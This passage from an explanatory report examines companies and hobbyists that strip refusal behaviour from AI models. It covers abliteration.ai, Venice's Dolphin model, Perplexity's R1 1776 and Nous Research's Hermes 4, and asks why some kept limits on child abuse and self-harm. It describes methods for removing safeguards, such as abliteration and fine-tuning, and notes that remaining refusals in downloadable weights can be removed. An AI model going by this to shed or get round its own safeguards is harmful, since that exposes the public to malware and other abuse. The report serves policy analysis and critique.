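The company mainly argues that defenders need help with work that looks like an attack. *Build the cyber tooling other models refuse* gives the examples of a security team that reproduces a known flaw in an isolated system to make sure a patch works before installing it, and an authorised tester who wants a script to list the user accounts on a client's network. In the company's illustration, an ordinary model refuses and abliteration.ai's complies. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), a blog post by the IT firm famesystems, adds that the company reports strong early demand for testing AI agents like those banks use, for example to see whether someone can trick them into unauthorised actions.

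These are real needs, though other defenders' experience suggests that an unaltered open model sometimes meets them. The harder problem is telling defenders from attackers. The request for the network script includes a reference number for the authorised test, which a criminal could make up. The company argues in *LLM guardrails vs policy gateway* that a gateway can take account of who is asking and for which project, while a general safety filter cannot. But the customer supplies that information and writes the rules, so the gateway helps an honest company control its own staff but does little about a dishonest customer.

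abliteration.ai knows little about its customers. famesystems reports that it requires no standard identity check, because it considers such checks poor at separating legitimate use from abuse. It also keeps no record of prompts or replies by default. That protects a security team's confidential work, but it could leave investigators without evidence after a crime.

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation". Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in altered versions of leading models. Gizmodo considered removing all safeguards a reckless response to the real problem of excessive refusals.

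The criticism grew in October, when the company launched a cheaper model based on one from DeepSeek. Days earlier, researchers had disclosed serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The company said the model was for "product owners and defenders", but Wright (2026), in *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘*, pointed out that attackers might want it as much as defenders did. The two fixed limits don't address this complaint, because neither concerns hacking.

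### Two companies that changed the weights and released them

Venice, a commercial service that offers 144 AI models, has most of the same advantages as abliteration.ai but made a different choice. 10a Labs reports that Venice commissioned Hartford to make a Dolphin version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Hartford used fine-tuning and a form of abliteration. The resulting model reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and 10a Labs does not mention Venice asking to keep refusals on any subject.

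Venice sells access to uncensored models, but the weights of the commissioned model are also public. Other accounts on Hugging Face have published 73 repackaged versions, about 30 times the average for an uncensored release. 10a Labs also found 77 GitHub projects that use the model or Venice's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals. Any filters Venice applies to requests on its own service don't affect the copies.

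In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it trained further to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese political censorship. Perplexity targeted this one class of value refusals and published the weights, so anyone can download and run the modified model without using Perplexity's service.

### Which advantage explains the limits

Nous Research and abliteration.ai both have staff, and both have tested their models for refusals. Staff and testing help a developer carry out a choice, but they explain little about the limits these two developers kept. Nous Research's special scoring required only a decision about three categories, and abliteration.ai's fixed limits rely on a free classifier. On *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, abliteration.ai cites its own test, which found 3 refusals in 100 harmful requests, and presents the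 low number as a selling point, much as Weidmann does for Heretic.

Having paying customers doesn't explain the limits well either. Security firms pay abliteration.ai for fewer refusals, and Venice's customers can buy models advertised for uncensored role-play. Some business customers may avoid a supplier linked to child abuse material, but they might also dislike one that helps with biological weapons. Neither of abliteration.ai's fixed limits specifically covers such weapons.

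Both companies kept refusals that protect children and people at risk of suicide, and this choice of subjects is the best clue to their reasons. A developer who ranked refusals by how many people they might save would start with weapons capable of mass killing. Refusals about self-harm are an especially odd choice on principle because they mainly protect the user, and Hartford's argument that a machine should obey its owner is stronger there than for requests that endanger others.

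Some countries ban written depictions of child abuse, and parents have blamed chatbots for their children's self-harm, so law and reputation better explain the limits on these subjects. Malware is different. Gizmodo reported in September that no federal policy required American developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so a company that left out refusals about malware risked criticism but broke no rule requiring them.

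Legal exposure probably matters more to abliteration.ai than to a hobbyist. A hobbyist uploads a file and takes no part in what strangers later generate with it. abliteration.ai's service generates every reply and charges for it, so the company would find it much harder to blame an illegal text entirely on the user. The company can also be named, sued or cut off by its payment provider, while many hobbyists publish under pseudonyms.

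Hosting matters less for Nous Research, since anyone can run Hermes 4 themselves. Reputation is the more likely reason the company kept some limits. The technical report names its authors and ranks models by how seldom they refuse. Without the reversed scoring, a model would have ranked higher for helping a trafficker, and the authors would have had to defend that result.

Both explanations are inferences, and the developers may simply have found these subjects abhorrent. That is probably part of the reason, but most hobbyists surely feel the same about child abuse, so it can't explain why the companies kept a limit and hobbyists usually don't. The companies had more to lose, and abliteration.ai also had an easy place to put its limits. These pressures don't always produce a limit in the weights, as the case of Venice shows, since it also has a name and customers of its own.

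A hobbyist who only publishes weights cannot copy abliteration.ai's filter, which works because every request passes through the company's computers. famesystems reports that the company does not offer its altered weights for download. If someone leaked them, the leaked copy would not include the two limits. Anyone who wants an altered GLM-5.3 without the filter can already download one from another maker. Any refusals that Hermes 4 has kept are part of its weights, but anyone who downloads them can remove those refusals with the usual tools.

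New rules could widen this difference. The Combating Terrorism Center raises the possibility of legal obligations for companies that develop or host models. Such obligations would give abliteration.ai a reason to add terrorism to its fixed limits. They would not apply to someone who runs a downloaded model at home, and they would affect the hobbyist who made it only if they also covered publishing the weights.
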